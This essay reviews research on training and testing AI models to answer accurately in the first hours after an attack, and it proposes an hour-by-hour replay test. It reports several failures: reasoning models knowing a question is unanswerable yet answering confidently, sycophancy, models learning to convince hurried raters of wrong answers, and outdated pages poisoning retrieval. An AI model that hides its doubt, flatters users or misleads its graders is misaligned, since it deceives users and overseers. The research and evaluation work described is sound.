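*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing details and answers that had changed since training. It also compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average. They often made up the missing detail, and sometimes expressed doubt in their intermediate steps but gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models could recognize that a question had no answer and still not tell the user.

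Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model family after each stage of its training. Training on example answers and preferences made the models better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question. Reinforcement learning on maths and other checkable tasks then undid part of the gain. A developer who trains restraint early and reasoning later therefore has to test restraint again at the end.

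The models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so the 24% is weak evidence about today's models. But the likely cause, rewarding only right answers, could affect any model trained that way. A system prompt describing when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models, so a company could use one as a stopgap while it changes the training.

### Training a model to search

Researchers have mostly tried to make models search less, because searching takes time and money. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes several methods that train a model to rely on memory and search only when it must.

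Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that training a model to search only when it needs to is easy to get wrong. When they rewarded only right answers, the model soon searched for nearly every question. When they subtracted a fixed amount for every search, it stopped making searches it needed, and its performance collapsed. They then had the model try each question with search on and with search off, and penalised searching only if the model could answer without it or had searched more than necessary. On seven sets of questions, a Qwen model trained this way got 48.7% right with about one search per question. The most accurate other method got 49.8% right with more than two searches per question.

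An assistant asked about an attack should err towards searching, since an unnecessary search takes seconds and skipping a necessary one can lead it to deny real deaths. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested some commercial models on 200 questions about news from November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions but only 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, and was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. In most of the other cases it chose "not enough information", so it seems to have identified questions it couldn't answer unaided without using the search tool that would have answered them.

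GPT-5 mini and Grok relied partly on wording to recognise when to search. On a scale from −1 to 1, they scored about 0.84 when a news question contained a cue such as a year or "recent", and just under 0.6 when it didn't. "Who shot those people at Ostrand station?" contains no such cue. Training on undated questions about new events might help, though the researchers did not try it.

A company may not need training to make a model look up current events. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces an extracted system prompt that requires the model to browse for any question about current events. Instructions also make the Mistral result harder to interpret. The researchers told that model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but because of a bug in their code, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction.

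### Training a model to weigh conflicting pages

Suzgun and colleagues attributed most errors on same-day news to retrieval, but *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often went wrong after retrieving everything they needed, because other pages misled them. The difference is probably due to the questions. Suzgun and colleagues' BBC questions asked for details that a search could easily miss, while many of Hu and colleagues' 144 questions came from experts who had refined them until leading models failed. An assistant is likely to face both problems in the first hours of an attack.

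Hu and colleagues also gave models fixed sets of pages. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly from the right pages alone, and 64.6% when the set also included outdated ones. It scored 43.1% when irrelevant pages, old claims under new dates and invented facts were mixed in, and 34.0% when the researchers also hid the web addresses. Swapping the addresses of good and bad pages lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The models judged pages largely by their addresses, which makes them vulnerable to sites like the one that invented the hero of Bondi Beach. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini filter the pages for relevance and reliability before answering, its score with visible addresses rose from 43.1% to 57.6% without any training.

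Old pages can also overturn what a model already knows. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested this with official advice, laws and rules that had since changed. One outdated page reversed about a third of the answers that two open models had got right without it. Telling the models the date barely helped. When the researchers added a note saying when the old advice had stopped applying, the two larger models gave the current answer in at least 47 of 50 cases. Ranking results partly by date helped less, reducing the reversals by 4.6 to 10 points. A news search could attach a similar note, such as "police replaced this figure at 11:30 p.m.", to every early article about Ostrand.

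In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained this kind of judgement directly. They fine-tuned four open models on roughly 900 examples in which the model notes what each page supports, decides how the pages conflict, and then answers with citations or refuses. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and needless refusals, the untrained models scored at most 0.43 and the trained ones at least 0.83. The trained models still worked this way when the researchers cut the instructions from 1,965 words to 40. Training on the final answers alone worked less well.

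The trained models were not consistently better at choosing the right answer when one existed. Answers are also scored only against the supplied pages, so if all of them repeat a false name, repeating it counts as correct. Only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples involved misinformation. A developer preparing a model for the first hours of an attack would need far more such examples, including some where more pages support the false story than the true one.

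### Training for citations and good sources

A developer can reward a model when the page it cites contains the claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) defines one such reward as 0.6 times a score for support plus 0.4 times a score for format. A grading model compares each statement with the cited snippet and rates the support as full, partial or none. An answer with well-formatted links that support none of its claims could still earn up to 0.4. The grader also rates a statement as fully supported if most of it is, which is too lenient for "Police have arrested a man, Ivo Sandrel" when the page reports the arrest but doesn't name the man.

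*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a stricter approach that breaks a complex question into single facts and requires each fact to be correctly cited and linked to the final answer. Models trained this way did better on several search benchmarks than models rewarded only for the final answer. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, training raised the share of supported claims that had a citation by 36 percentage points on average, but the share of cited pages that supported the claims they were cited for barely changed.

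A page can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. A post that accuses Michael Mallinson fully supports the sentence "a post accuses Michael Mallinson", so a citation reward would pass it. Mishra and colleagues trained models to label the quality of each source, but they derived the labels from web addresses and warn against treating them as a ranking of publishers. Better training examples would be labeled by whether the source could have known the fact it reported, as a hospital knows how many people died there. Journalists could label such examples from past attacks, though nobody seems to have published a set.

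### Training for loaded questions

Training a model to notice an absurd premise takes few examples. In 2023 Shengding Hu and colleagues did it with a few hundred questions like "How many eyes does the sun have?" The premise of "Why did anarchists attack Ostrand station?" is harder to catch because nothing in the model's memory contradicts it. The model has to search, find no support for the premise, and say so. Training it to do this requires pairing each question with saved pages.

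Sycophancy poses the same difficulty. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reduced it in 2023 by fine-tuning models on invented exchanges in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. They kept only claims the models could already judge, but no model can judge a claim about this morning's attack from memory. A developer could instead give the model the same news pages with messages from three users, one blaming anarchists, another nationalists and the third nobody, and reward it for reporting the same facts to all three.

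Preference training can make sycophancy worse. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. A user who is sure that anarchists carried out an attack may well give a thumbs-down when the assistant finds no evidence against them.

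### Training for tone

Human ratings are better for training tone than for training factual accuracy, because a person can recognise a lecture or a gushing reply without knowing the facts of the event. Developers can also train a model to adopt an overall manner from a written description. Sharan Maiya and colleagues did this in 2025 with 11 personalities and three small open models. When users tried to talk the models out of the manner, it held up better if it had been trained than if it had been set by a system prompt. The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

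That result doesn't show which manner suits a bereaved person. The experiment on warm answers also showed that changing the tone can make answers less accurate. A developer can reduce that risk by asking raters to compare replies that contain the same facts, so that they reward only the wording, and by repeating the accuracy tests afterwards. Raters working at a desk may favour an effusive reply that doesn't suit the woman whose brother isn't answering his phone, so people who have staffed a disaster helpline would be better judges.

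### What training can't supply

Some mistakes begin outside the model. Training the model can't do much if the product's router never runs a search, or if the newest police statement isn't in the search index.

Publishers also decide what an assistant may read. Suzgun and colleagues cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, that found no BBC material in ChatGPT's answers about UK news, and they attribute the gap to licensing. They also suspect that poor indexing of pages in Hindi script contributed to the chatbots' low scores in that language. A developer can train a model to search in the local language, but the model can use a local newspaper only if someone has indexed it and obtained permission.

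And an hour after the Ostrand shooting, no licence or index would produce the gunman's motive.

### Who can mark the answers?

Training with rewards requires someone or something to grade the answers. In the first hours after a shooting, a rater can't know whether the man in a viral photo is the gunman, and may trust whichever answer sounds more certain. Tom Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive text. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing people who had little time to check its answers that wrong ones were right.

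Suppose an assistant answers a question an hour after a shooting, and raters mark the answer a month later, once the facts are known. "The hospital has reported two deaths" would look wrong because seven people died, while a lucky guess at the gunman's name would look right. Training on those marks would reward guessing, so raters should mark each claim against what anyone could have known when the assistant answered.

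### A replay test

A university or a group of newsrooms could build a test on that principle. As soon as police confirm an attack, a program would run a fixed set of searches and save the full results, including pictures, posts and publication times. It would repeat the searches after 1, 3, 6, 24 and 72 hours. Some searches should use loaded wording, and some should be in the local language.

The program has to save pages as events unfold, because newsrooms rewrite articles and search engines can't reliably show results as they appeared on an earlier day. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that in stock-prediction tests, even a strict date filter let later information through.

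Two journalists would then list the claims in circulation and decide whether the evidence supported each claim at each of the saved times. A third would settle disagreements. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model work out the earliest date a claim was publicly knowable. Using this prompt would speed up the work, but it gives only the day, and after an attack the minute can matter.

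Testers would give each model the saved pages, tell it the time, and ask neutral questions, leading questions, and questions a frightened user might ask. The event has to be more recent than the model's training data, or that data may include how it ended. Testers would catch most such cases by asking the same questions without the pages.

For answers given at 7:10 p.m. on the evening of the Ostrand shooting, the marks might be:

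| Claim in the answer | What later emerged | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The central hospital has reported two deaths | Seven people died | Supported |
| Seven people died | True | Unsupported guess |
| Police have not said who fired | Prosecutors later charged Ivo Sandrel | Supported |
| Ivo Sandrel did it | Prosecutors charged him | Serious error |
| Anarchists did it | No evidence of this emerged | Serious error |

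An answer should also lose marks for omitting the police warning to stay away, or a model could score well by refusing every question. The sourcing mark would cover whether the cited page contains the claim, whether that source could have known it, and whether a newer figure was available. People with experience of helping survivors would mark tone. The testers should publish the three marks separately, because if they were averaged, an answer that named an innocent man could still score well for its tone and sourcing.

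False accusations should be rare, so the test has to be large. If a model makes no false accusations in 300 independent answers, its true error rate could still be about 1%. Answers about one attack all draw on the same pages, so 300 of them provide much less evidence than 300 spread over dozens of events. Collecting that many events might take a year or more.

Published work could supply several parts. Suzgun and colleagues have a system for writing questions from the day's news. Hu and colleagues have fixed sets of conflicting pages and a program that diagnoses whether an error began with the search or the reading. They also found that 86% of the errors in existing answer keys arose because the facts or the web pages had changed. A replay key wouldn't go out of date this way, because it records what people could know at a stated time. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) also uses fresh news, but its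 instructions for writing questions favour answers unlikely to change, which would exclude a rising death toll.

Automatic graders could do some of the grading. In 88% of the cases that people checked in AbstentionBench, a language model correctly judged whether a model had declined to answer. The graders used by Mishra and colleagues scored 0.78 for agreement with people on whether pages supported the claims, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.41 on whether an answer had properly handled a conflict between pages, so people should judge that, and probably tone as well.

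The new parts of the test would be the hour-by-hour archive of real tragedies, the record of what could be known at each point, the separate count of false accusations, and the scores for tone. Saved pages bypass an assistant's own search, so testers would also need to ask the public assistants a few questions while a tragedy is unfolding and record whether each one searched.

The archive would hold false accusations against real people as well as copyrighted articles, so its keepers would have to restrict access and get permission from publishers. Developers could use the marks from some events as training rewards, as long as the testers kept other events secret.
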